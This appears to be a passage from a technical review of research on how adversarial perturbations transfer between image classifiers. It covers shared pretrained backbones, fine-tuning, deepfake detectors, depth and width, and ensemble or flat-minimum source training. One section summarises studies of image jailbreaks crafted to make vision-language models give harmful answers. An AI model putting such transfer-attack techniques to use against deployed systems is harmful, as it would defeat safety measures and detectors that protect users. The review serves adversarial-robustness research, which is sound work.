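| Backbones | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained to add colour | 88–90% | 98–99% | 25–27% | 50% |
| Sixteen trained in other ways | 48–63% | 64–85% | 25–50% | 44–50% |

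These rates include errors on clean images. Random guessing gives error rates of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, close to the rates for the colour-trained backbones. Those networks may have been poor classifiers even on clean images, so their high error rates aren't good evidence of transfer.

The researchers claim that knowing the backbone's weights is about as useful as knowing everything else about how the target was trained. To test this, they fine-tuned two matching sets of networks with different batch sizes and used one set to attack the other. An attack using the backbone's weights did at least as well on average. But both sets started from the same pretrained ResNet-50, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the weights still benefited from the shared start. The researchers tested no pairs with different backbones, so their results can't show how much transfer the shared weights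 add.

### How much fine-tuning removes

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested a similar attack on the features of public vision transformers in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. Perturbations made on one pretrained network usually transferred weakly, and at best moderately, to classifiers built on another. Transfer was more likely, though still inconsistent, between networks of different sizes pretrained with the same method. Perturbations were far more effective when the target classifier used the same frozen backbone.

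Pulfer and colleagues then fine-tuned three backbones on ImageNet in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, froze the original weights and learned small corrections to some of them. These corrections had rank 8, so the correction to a 768 by 768 weight matrix had only 12,288 adjustable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the matrix itself.

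The table gives accuracy on Imagenette when the attacker computed the perturbations on the original public network. The feature attack uses only the backbone, while the classification attack also uses a head trained on top of it. Lower accuracy means the perturbations transferred better.

| Attack | Backbone | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
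| Features | MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| Features | MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| Classification | DINOv2 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Classification | MAE | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| Classification | MSN | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA left nearly all of the inherited weakness in place, while full fine-tuning removed most of it. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* found instead that the backbone attack worked well however the developer had tuned the target. The amount of fine-tuning may explain this conflict. Pulfer and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million images, while the other study used much smaller datasets that may have changed the weights less. The other study also counted existing errors as successful attacks, which would make attacks on inaccurate targets look more successful.

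Full fine-tuning made perturbations computed on the old weights less effective, but it didn't necessarily make these networks robust. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a direct attack on the new weights still succeeded.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of manipulation, such as swapped faces, and the fifth contained all of them.

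This gives 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. Using each detector as the source, the researchers perturbed 2,000 manipulated images, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, to make it classify them as authentic. They used AutoAttack and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that, at each of its 100 steps, averaged its gradient over ten small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and additions of noise. Both attacks succeeded on the source more than 99% of the time on average.

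Mamede and colleagues compared source-target pairs that shared one characteristic with pairs that didn't, while holding the other characteristics fixed. A simple average over pairs with the same architecture would be misleading if those pairs also differed in other ways. The table gives the resulting differences in transfer rate. The paper uses "backbone" to mean only the architecture, so two detectors with the same backbone may have started from different weights.

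| Characteristic shared by source and target | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | +22.3 points | +13.5 points |
| Kind of pretraining | +9.4 points | +21.3 points |
| Training data | +3.2 points | +19.0 points |
| General type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 points | +7.1 points |

All these differences were statistically significant. Architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered most for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that sharing an architecture makes detectors respond to pixels in similar ways, while sharing data gives them similar features, and that each attack exploits one kind of similarity more than the other. They didn't measure gradients or features, so this is speculation. The explanation is consistent with the Carlini–Wagner attack's use of random transformations,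 which should average out some details peculiar to one architecture.

### Separating shared weights from shared pretraining

The 21.3 points for shared pretraining do not measure the effect of shared starting weights, because two detectors pretrained on ImageNet have the same starting weights only if they also have the same architecture. A ResNet-34 and a vision transformer can learn from the same images, but their weights do not correspond.

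The source and target have the same architecture in only 120 of the 870 comparisons that hold their architectures and training data fixed. Even if sharing pretraining raised transfer in those 120 by the maximum of 100 points, the other 750 would still need an average gain of almost 9 points to produce the overall figure. Shared pretraining must therefore help the Carlini–Wagner attack transfer even between networks that can't share weights, presumably because they learned similar features from the same data.

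The most relevant pairs for shared starting weights are the 240 that match in both architecture and pretraining and differ only in the data used for fine-tuning. Mamede and colleagues give no average for this group, but their other AutoAttack results limit what it could be:

- The reported averages imply that the 540 pairs with the same architecture had a transfer rate of roughly 26%. Of these, 240 also shared their pretraining and 300 did not.
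- All 1,800 pairs with different pretraining, whatever their architectures, had an average rate of only 2% to 3%. Even if every success came from the 300 pairs with the same architecture, their average could be no higher than about 18%.
- The remaining 240 pairs must then average at least about 35% to bring the overall figure to 26%. If the 300 pairs had no successes at all, the 240 would average almost 60%.

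The calculated transfer rate was roughly 35% to 60% when detectors shared both architecture and pretraining, and at most about 18% when they shared only the architecture. The same calculation for the Carlini–Wagner attack gives a range too wide to be useful.

This large difference appeared even though the detectors in each pair were fine-tuned on different data. But detectors with the same pretrained weights have also, in effect, learned from the same pretraining images. Separating these influences would require pretraining one architecture twice on the same data, with different random starts, and then fine-tuning several networks from each set of pretrained weights. If transfer was higher between networks from the same pretraining run than between networks from different runs, the shared weights would explain the difference. Mamede and colleagues also trained each detector only once, with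 the same seed, so their results don't show how much transfer varies between training runs.

### Average transfer and the best of many sources

Across all pairs, the average transfer rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. These averages are low partly because 3,000 of the 3,540 pairs have different architectures. Mamede and colleagues also estimated the risk from an attacker with many source networks by counting how often at least one of the perturbations available for an image fooled the target. They call this an oracle because the attacker would have to know which perturbation to use.

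| Sources available | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, averaged over all pairs | 7.2% | 19.5% | – |
| Best of all 59 other detectors | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Best of the detectors with a different architecture and without the target's full training set | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |

The last row excludes every source with the same architecture as the target, and therefore every source with the same starting weights. An attacker could still fool the average detector on nearly two thirds of the images. Sharing pretrained weights makes it much easier to find a good source, but shared weights aren't necessary when the attacker has many other sources to try. These figures are upper limits for this collection of detectors, since an attacker without feedback from the target wouldn't know which perturbation to choose for each image.

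### Vision-language models

Shared pretrained parts don't always lead to transfer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 models that answer questions about images. In these models, a vision backbone turns the image into features, a small connector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers usually take the vision backbone and language model from earlier projects and start the connector from random weights.

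The researchers looked for images that would make a model give harmful answers. They always succeeded on the model they attacked, but the images had little or no effect on other models. Sharing a vision backbone or a language model made no noticeable difference.

Transfer appeared only between models that were much more closely related. In one test, the source and three targets shared the same vision backbone, language model and random starting weights for the connector. The source was trained on one dataset, and each target on that dataset and at least one other. Another AI model scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The perturbation raised this score from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the targets, compared with about 87.5% on the source, so roughly a third to three fifths of the increase carried over.

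Different training schedules prevented transfer, even between models that began with identical weights. Images made for a model whose connector and language model were trained together from the beginning didn't transfer to one whose connector was first trained alone. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the second model's connector had already changed by the time its language model began training. In effect, the two models began joint training with different connectors.

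Images made for a model after one pass through its training data also worked less well on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the score for harmful answers was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. Two more passes, starting from the exact weights the attacker used, were therefore enough to remove most of the effect. This resembles Pulfer and colleagues' result for full fine-tuning, although the score isn't comparable with a transfer rate for image classifiers.

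### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation for this difference between image classifiers and vision-language models. They distinguish perturbations of a network's input from perturbations of its internal representation, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces. Different networks receive the same inputs, but they can represent the same information differently.

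Suppose one network computes its output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x. A second network represents the same information in different coordinates, related to the first by an invertible matrix Q:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x),  w̃ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any perturbation of the input therefore affects them equally. But if an attacker adds a perturbation δ directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are usually different.

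For example, suppose the first network represents an image as (2, 1) and outputs the first number. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (1, 2), and outputs the second number, so both networks output 2. Subtracting 3 from the first number in each representation changes the first network's output to −1 but leaves the second network's output at 2.

If Q is a random rotation or reflection and δ is the best L2 perturbation for the first network, its effect on the second network is cos θ times its effect on the first, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. As with unrelated directions in pixel space, this cosine has a typical size of 1/√H, where H is the number of entries in the representation. With 512 entries, the perturbation would typically have about 4% of its original effect, and half the time it would push in the wrong direction.

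Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Perturbations of the images transferred with little or no loss of success, but perturbations of the internal layers transferred much less well. Among the internal perturbations, those at the first layer tested transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations differ less there. Using up to seven source networks together didn't improve transfer.

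In a vision-language model, the image reaches the language model through the connector, so Gupta and colleagues argue that changing the image is like changing the language model's internal representation. No two of the vision-language models they compared had similar representations just after the connector. Models with the same language model had similar representations in its final layer, but an attack has to pass through the earlier layers first. Language models fine-tuned from the same model tend to share weaknesses in their internal representations that independently developed models mostly lack.

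This account may also explain why the connector's starting weights and early training mattered so much in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. Models that begin with the same connector may continue to use similar coordinates, whereas a different training schedule could lead them to use different coordinates. But the theory covers only networks that compute exactly the same function, and real networks differ in more than their coordinates. Gupta and colleagues describe their similarity measures as heuristic, so high similarity doesn't guarantee transfer.

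If the explanation is right, shared starting weights should matter more for attacks on internal representations than for ordinary image perturbations, because two classifiers can respond to pixels in similar ways even if their hidden layers use unrelated coordinates. The near absence of transfer between vision-language models is therefore weak evidence about transfer between image classifiers with different starting weights.

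## How depth changes the correlation

"Depth" can mean the number of layers in a network, the layer at which researchers compare two networks, or the layer an attack targets. Each could affect transfer differently. Adding layers usually also adds weights, so the effect of depth is easy to confuse with that of capacity (loosely, how complex a function a network can fit). Capacity also grows with width, the number of units or filters in each layer.

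### How small differences could accumulate

If two networks differ slightly in every layer, the differences can add up in their input gradients. The simplest case is a deep linear network, which multiplies the image x by L weight matrices in turn and has no non-linear functions. Its score for a label is

s(x) = vᵀW_L … W₂W₁x

and its input gradient is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ … W_Lᵀv. The calculation of the gradient starts with v and multiplies it by one transposed matrix per layer.

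Let a second network have the same v but different matrices. Suppose every layer has n units and all the weights are random, with mean zero and variance 1/n. Each weight has a correlation of c with the corresponding weight in the other network and is independent of all the rest. If the two partly computed gradients are a and b, their expected dot product after the next matrix is c(a · b), while their expected squared lengths stay the same. Each layer therefore multiplies the alignment by about c, and after L layers it is about

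cᴸ

The width n cancels out, and affects only how closely a particular pair of networks follows this average.

In a residual network, such as a ResNet, each block adds its output to its input. A linear block of this kind has the matrix I + sW, where I leaves its input unchanged and s sets the size of the block's own contribution. The unchanged part is the same in both networks, so it preserves the dot product a · b. The random part adds s²c(a · b), and the mixed terms average zero. Since the squared lengths grow by a factor of 1 + s², each block multiplies the alignment by about

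(1 + s²c) / (1 + s²)

With c = 0.95 and s² = 0.1, this factor is 0.995.

| Layers or blocks | Alignment, plain network | Alignment, residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

At 50 layers, a transferred attack would need 13 times the direct attack's budget in the plain network but only 1.3 times in the residual one.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't predict the alignment of trained networks. The model assumes that the correlation c stays the same as networks get deeper. If c were 0.995 in a 50-layer plain network, the alignment would be 0.78, about the same as with five layers at 0.95. The model also assumes that the differences between the two networks at one layer are unrelated to those at other layers, but training adjusts all the layers together. Two deep linear networks that learn the same function have identical input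 gradients, however deep they are and however much their matrices differ.

When networks start from independent weights, c is close to zero at first, so the model predicts almost no alignment in a plain network of any depth. But BenShmuel found alignment after a few training steps in both small fully connected networks and a VGG-11. Depth should therefore reduce alignment only to the extent that training fails to compensate for the differences between layers.

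### Shattered gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar calculation for the gradients of one randomly initialized network at two different inputs. It assumes that half the ReLU units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. The correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ in a plain network and (3/4)ᴸ in a residual network without batch normalization, a step that rescales the units' outputs. The formulas above give the same results with s² = 1 and c = ½, since half the units active for one input are also active for the other.

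After ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001 in the plain network and 0.06 in the residual one. Batch normalization slows the decline in residual networks to roughly 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For a 100-layer residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues predicted a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's contribution was scaled by 0.1. In untrained convolutional networks given CIFAR-10 images, the gradients lost their visible structure with depth much faster without skip connections.

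These results don't measure how closely two networks' gradients agree. A linear network has the same gradient at every input, so its gradients never shatter, but they may still align poorly with those of another linear network. Shattering more directly affects how useful a gradient remains as an attack moves away from the clean image. Wu and colleagues averaged noise out of the source network's gradient and attributed that noise to shattering. However, an image and its slightly perturbed version probably share far more active units than two unrelated images do. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect shattering to decrease during training.

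### Deeper sources and deeper targets

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing depth alone. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with 500 units in every hidden layer, and computed FGSM perturbations with a budget of 40 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the share of perturbed images that the target network misclassified.

| Source | Target with 2 hidden layers | Target with 4 | Target with 8 |
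|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers | – | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| 4 hidden layers | 43.1% | – | 44.8% |
| 8 hidden layers | 29.2% | 29.0% | – |

Deeper sources produced perturbations that transferred less well, while the target's depth made almost no difference. Width was constant, but the number of weights rose from about 0.65 million with two hidden layers to 2.15 million with eight, so the experiment doesn't separate depth from total capacity. (The study also included a network with no hidden layers, which was the best source. That network would be a linear classifier, which normally can't reach the 98% test accuracy reported for all the MNIST networks, so its results are harder to interpret.)

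Lower alignment can't be the whole explanation, because the cosine is the same in both directions and the transfer rates are not. The two-layer network's perturbations fooled the eight-layer network on 49.4% of images, but only 29.2% transferred in the opposite direction. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, attribute such asymmetries to differences in the lengths of the networks' gradients. For this to explain the results here, deeper targets would have to be more sensitive to perturbations but less aligned with the sources, and the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly. Alternatively, a deep source's gradient at the clean image may be a poor guide over a step as large as 40.

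An iterative attack recomputes the gradient, so it should suffer less from this second problem. There is some support for this in Wu and colleagues' ImageNet results, with a budget of 15 and five steps for the iterative attack:

| Source | Attack | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | FGSM | 51.8% | 45.1% | 41.1% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-101 | FGSM | 38.9% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 28.7% |
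| ResNet-18 | I-FGSM | 58.0% | 51.7% | 49.2% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-101 | I-FGSM | 41.6% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 43.2% |

With a single step, the deeper source, ResNet-101, did worse than ResNet-18 against every target. With five steps, it was still much worse against the VGG networks, but it nearly matched ResNet-18 on DenseNet-121 and beat it on DenseNet-161. The two sources differ in block type as well as depth, so depth may not explain all of these results. The CIFAR-10 experiments, which used FGSM, gave mixed results. Transfer to a DenseNet fell from 71.6% with ResNet-20 as the source to 40.3% with ResNet-56, but examples made on ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-20 slightly more often than examples made on ResNet-44.

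Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks. Untargeted I-FGSM perturbations transferred close to 100% of the time between networks of different depths within the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families, but often much less to other families. Depth therefore seems to matter less than architecture. However, the perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, almost five times the common limit of 16/255. When nearly every perturbation transfers, a modest effect of depth can't show up.

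Source depth also made little difference in attacks on commercial services. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested nine attack methods, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 as sources, against image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. For object recognition, the deeper sources' success rates differed from ResNet-18's by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For gender classification, ResNet-50's success rate was about two percentage points lower than ResNet-18's, a sizeable relative difference because average success rates on that task were only 3% to 12%.

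Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found that deeper ResNets were easier targets. Averaged over 14 attacks, the success rate rose from 79.1% for ResNet-18 to 83.3% for ResNet-50 and 86.7% for ResNet-152. Small networks such as AlexNet tended to be better sources and harder targets. These rates call for caution because several kinds of transferred attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, while direct attacks averaged 87%. Something other than the perturbations, such as differences in how the networks prepare input images, may have caused some of the errors.

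None of these studies reproduces the linear model's comparison, in which the source and target get deeper together and differ only in their weights. The closest is Anwar and colleagues' work on transformers, where attacks of unlimited size transferred less well between networks with different seeds as both got deeper, which is what the linear model would predict.

### Width and capacity

Mądry and colleagues concluded that greater capacity reduces transfer and makes the two networks' gradients less correlated. They tested width rather than depth, doubling the number of filters in both layers of a convolutional network on MNIST and comparing pairs that started from different random weights. With ordinary training, the wider target classified transferred images only slightly more accurately. Training the networks on FGSM examples made their gradients markedly less correlated, so the training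 method seems to have mattered more than the width.

The table compares a small ResNet with a version ten times as wide on CIFAR-10. It gives each target network's accuracy on clean images and on seven-step PGD images generated using an independently initialized copy of the same network.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Small | 92.7% | 6.6% |
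| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | Small | 79.4% | 57.7% |
| On PGD examples | Wide | 87.3% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, transfer was stronger between the wide networks, the opposite of the general claim. With PGD training, the wide target was more accurate than the small one both under attack and on clean images. The attack removed 27% of the small network's accuracy and 26% of the wide one's, so nearly all of the wide network's advantage under attack came from its higher accuracy on clean images.

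Where larger networks resist transferred attacks better, the reason may be smaller input gradients rather than lower alignment. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that input gradients shrank as capacity grew. Under the linear rule, a smaller gradient in the target makes any perturbation less effective, even a perfectly aligned one. Larger networks in that study resisted gradient-based attacks better but had no such advantage against the Carlini–Wagner attack. This suggests that small gradients hindered one kind of attack without removing the vulnerability.

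Demontis and colleagues found that perturbations from less complex source models transferred better, but they varied complexity mainly through the strength of regularization rather than through model size. Their result is a reason to prefer smoother source networks, but it doesn't show that removing layers would help.

### Agreement at successive layers

Researchers can also compare two networks layer by layer without changing either one's depth. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. It measures how closely the similarities between pairs of images in one network's layer match those in the other's. Reordering or rotating the units doesn't change the score.

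Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) showed in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* that CKA can overstate how similarly two networks respond to changes in an image. For each image x, they made a new image x′ by adjusting random pixels until a chosen layer of one network gave almost the same output for both. They then put x and x′ through a second network and used CKA to measure how similar its outputs were. A high score means the second network also ignores the differences the first ignores, so the two share invariances.

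In both ResNet-18 and VGG-16, networks that differed only in their random starts shared fewer invariances in later layers than in early ones. For two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, ordinary CKA at the last layer before the output was 0.97, but the shared-invariance score was only 0.56 to 0.61, depending on which network served as the reference. The two networks gave the same label to 35% to 52% of the constructed images.

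Training on adversarially perturbed images raised the score at the layer before the output to about 0.94, and later layers agreed almost as much as early ones. The decline with depth therefore comes from ordinary training and is not an unavoidable result of having more layers.

However, two networks that share invariances don't necessarily share vulnerabilities, because an invariance is a change that a network doesn't respond to, while an adversarial perturbation is one that it responds to strongly. Networks with different invariances are probably also sensitive to different changes, but Nanda and colleagues didn't measure transfer. Their constructed images also began as noise and could be much further from the originals than an adversarial attack's size limit would allow.

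Klause and Bunzel compared the layers of 20 ImageNet networks with CKA and reported that similarity was highest at the beginning, lower in the middle and slightly higher again near the end. Some of the high early similarity may be an artefact, because the most similar "first layer" was DataParallel, a software wrapper around the whole network whose output is normally the network's final prediction. They also found that networks were less similar overall when they differed more in number of layers.

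### Similarity as a predictor of transfer

If similar networks share vulnerabilities, a developer could estimate the risk to a new network by comparing it with existing ones. Klause and Bunzel tested this with four measures of correlation between CKA similarity and transfer rates, and found no consistent relationship. Overall similarity varied little, from 0.32 to 0.57, which would have made a relationship harder to detect. They also tried a score that compared only layers at similar relative depths. It ranged more widely, from 0.40 to 0.75, but predicted transfer no better.

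A decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests, seemed more successful. It used the similarity score and the two networks' numbers of layers to predict transfer rates for black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks, with a mean squared error close to zero. But most of these attacks had average transfer rates of 92% to 94%, with a standard deviation of about three points between networks, so always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 0.001. The numbers of layers could also have identified individual networks, allowing the tree to base its predictions on which networks were easy targets rather than on similarity. The tree predicted PGD transfer much less accurately, although PGD rates varied much more between networks and so left more for a useful predictor to explain.

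### Attacks aimed at a chosen layer

An attacker can choose a layer of the source network and compute pixel changes that alter that layer's output. This differs from the internal attacks that Gupta and colleagues studied, in which the attacker changes a layer's output directly. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, chose a photograph of the desired wrong class and minimised

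‖f_L(x′) − f_L(t)‖

where x′ is the perturbed image, t is the photograph and f_L is the output of layer L (here the number of a layer, not the total number). If x shows a dog and t an aeroplane, the attack makes the dog's features at that layer more like the aeroplane's. It takes ten steps with momentum, within an L-infinity budget of 0.07, or about 18/255.

The table compares the best layer with an ordinary targeted momentum attack. The target network was always a ResNet-50, and the researchers counted only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack.

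| Source and dataset | Best layer | Any wrong label, ordinary / layer attack | Chosen label, ordinary / layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Deep | 84.1% / 91.5% | 42.5% / 75.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Middle | 76.2% / 80.8% | 37.7% / 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Early to middle | 47.8% / 80.6% | 2.3% / 2.6% |

The best depth varied between source networks. For DenseNet-121, it also varied between datasets, with the best layer deep on CIFAR-10 but much earlier on ImageNet. When Inkawhich and colleagues changed the target network in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the pattern across the source's layers stayed the same. An attacker could therefore find a good layer by testing perturbations on another network of their own, without querying the real target.

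The best CIFAR-10 layers separated the classes well, which may explain why moving an image's features towards one example of a class also moved them towards the rest of that class. No layer of the ImageNet network separated the classes clearly. This could be why the attack caused many errors on ImageNet but rarely produced the chosen label. Inkawhich and colleagues consider these explanations inconclusive, because the layer that separated the classes best didn't always give the best transfer.

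The layer results also don't show that features become steadily more specific to one network with depth. If they did, early layers should always make the best targets for an attack. Early layers may be more alike across networks than later ones but have less influence on the final label, so the best layer to target could depend on the architecture and the dataset.

### Depth with the starting weights held fixed

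No published experiment appears to vary depth while controlling whether the source and target share their random starting weights. Mądry et al. and Nanda et al. gave the source and target different starting weights throughout. The studies of source and target depth compared networks with different numbers of layers, which can't share all their starting weights.

An experiment could compare transfer between networks that share starting weights and networks with different random ones, using pairs of equal depth, at several depths and a fixed width. To separate the effect of depth from that of capacity, researchers could add shallow networks with as many weights as the deep ones. For the MNIST networks above, a two-layer network would need about 1,120 units per layer to match the eight-layer one. Running the same iterative attack on versions with and without skip connections would also test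 whether these connections preserve alignment, as the linear model suggests.

If differences accumulate from layer to layer, shared starting weights should help transfer most in shallow networks, and the benefit should fade more slowly with depth in residual networks. Kwok and colleagues found that shallower networks are more stable during training, which is consistent with this prediction. But if training compensates for differences between layers, the agreement between networks with different starting weights could stay the same at every depth, even as the benefit of sharing them disappears.

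## Consequences for black-box attacks and for defences

An attacker who can't examine the target can still choose the source network, and this choice can matter more than the attack method. In one experiment, the same plain I-FGSM attack fooled a target on either 58% or 98% of images, depending only on how many source networks it used. Defenders must judge a network without knowing which sources an attacker will use.

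### Averaging over independently trained networks

An attacker can reduce r, the constant component specific to a single source network that extra attack steps don't remove, by averaging gradients over several networks. If these components are unrelated across networks, averaging over k networks shrinks r to 1/√k of its length and leaves the shared direction u unchanged. In the earlier example, where u had length 1 and r had length 2, the limit on the cosine with u rises from 0.45 with one source to 0.75 with five and 0.89 with fifteen.

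*What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (Gubri, 2023) gives a probabilistic argument for the same strategy. Even an attacker who knows the target's architecture, data and training procedure doesn't know its weights, because they depend on the random start and the order of the training batches. To the attacker, the target is one random draw from all the networks that this procedure could produce. Source networks trained with new seeds are further draws from the same distribution, so a perturbation that fools most of them will probably fool the target too.

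Gubri tested this with ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, using 50 steps of I-FGSM and a budget of 4/255. Each step used the gradient of one source network, and the attack rotated through them. Attacking fifteen networks therefore took no more computation than attacking one, although training fifteen took more.

| Sources | Total training epochs | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 130 | 57.8% |
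| 2 networks | 260 | 74.3% |
| 5 networks | 650 | 92.8% |
| 15 networks | 1,950 | 98.3% |
| 15 weight settings from one cyclical run | 225 | 90.8% |

Averaging over copies of one architecture doesn't remove the part of the perturbation specific to that architecture, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's design does better to mix several. When Gubri used one network from each of four designs, transfer to a fifth design ranged from 49.7% to 82.3%, depending on the target. Replacing each network with several weight settings from one cyclical training run, with the same amount of training, raised the range to 79.4–95.9%.

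### Several weight settings from one training run

The cyclical method, which Gubri took from Bayesian statistics, repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate while training a single network. The high rate at the beginning of each cycle moves the weights to a new region. Near the end of each cycle, the method adds a little noise to the weights and saves several settings. The 15 settings in the table came from five cycles and all descend from the same random starting weights.

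Gubri estimates that an attacker would need about 4.3 independently trained networks to match these settings, which would take 2.5 times as much training. Each of the five cycles therefore improved transfer almost as much as an independently trained network would. On CIFAR-10, too, transfer rose mainly with the number of cycles. Varying the number of settings saved per cycle from one to ten changed the transfer rate by less than two percentage points.

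If the shared random start had left a large peculiarity in all 15 settings, averaging couldn't have removed it, and the settings should have done much worse than independent networks. This is indirect evidence that a shared random start matters little after training at high learning rates. But the noise and the learning-rate schedule may also have made each setting a better source, which would hide some of the disadvantage of sharing a start.

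The method's largest advantages are partly numerical artefacts. With an L2 budget on CIFAR-10, it reached 92.4%, compared with 62.1% for 15 independent networks, but about 59% of the ordinary networks' gradients were so small that the attack software treated them as zero.

LGV ("large geometric vicinity") uses weights much closer to those of one network. It trains a fully trained network for ten more epochs at a constant high learning rate and saves the weights four times per epoch. This adds less than 8% to the training compute. Transfer from one ResNet-50 to another rose from 45.3% to 95.4%. (These rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because Gubri used different test images.) In a separate comparison, weights saved at an ordinary learning rate reached only 63.8%, so the saved weights apparently have to differ enough from one another.

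The improvement comes from combining the settings, since the original network was generally a better source than any single setting. Even adding random noise to the original weights at each attack step raised transfer to 60.6%, while adding noise directly to the input gradient made almost no difference.

Settings from one run probably still share some peculiarities. If half of r's squared length in the earlier example were common to the whole run, using more settings could never raise the cosine with u above 1/√3, or about 0.58. Consistent with this, Gubri found that LGV worked better when applied to several independently trained networks than to one.

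### Flat regions of the loss

Gubri suggests that the source's and target's losses have similar shapes but are slightly shifted. A perturbed image at a narrow peak of the source's loss may then miss the corresponding peak of the target's loss, while one at a broad peak will still be near the top.

For example, suppose the source's loss at a distance d from its peak is 5 − ½sd², where s measures the sharpness. The target's loss is the same function shifted by 2. With s = 2, the target's loss at the source's peak is only 1, so the target gives the correct label a probability of 37%. With s = 0.2, the loss is 4.6 and the probability is 1%.

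LGV produced broader peaks. It also found flatter regions in the space of weights: the largest curvature was 558 for the original network, 168 for individual weight settings and 30 for the average of those settings. Flatness can't fully explain transfer, though, because the individual settings were flatter than the original network but transferred less well.

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon trained networks directly for flatness. At each training step, their method moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. They used a distance of 0.4, eight times the usual value. This reduced accuracy on clean images but made the network a better source. The table compares five ways of training a single ResNet-50 source, with a budget of 4/255.

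| Source | Relative training cost | Transfer to ResNet-50 | To DenseNet-201 | To Inception v3 | To ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 44.5% | 16.4% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 0.7 | 51.5% | 18.7% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Average of LGV weights | 1.1 | 82.5% | 42.4% | 15.1% | 3.1% |
| Training for flatness | 2 | 85.7% | 55.6% | 20.5% | 4.0% |
| Slight adversarial training | 4 | 76.3% | 59.0% | 40.8% | 17.4% |

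Gubri and colleagues found evidence against some researchers' view that stopping early helps because networks learn robust features before non-robust ones. They trained source networks on the datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had altered to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. Transfer from both networks peaked shortly after the learning rate dropped and then declined, as it did with the original data. If the explanation were right, transfer from the network trained on non-robust features should have kept rising.

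### Slightly robust sources

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared ResNet-50 sources trained to withstand perturbations of different L2 lengths. They ran 300-step targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, using the logit loss, momentum and random transformations. The table shows how often the target network output the label the attacker chose.

| Target | Ordinary source | Source robust to length 0.1 | Source robust to length 1 |
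|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

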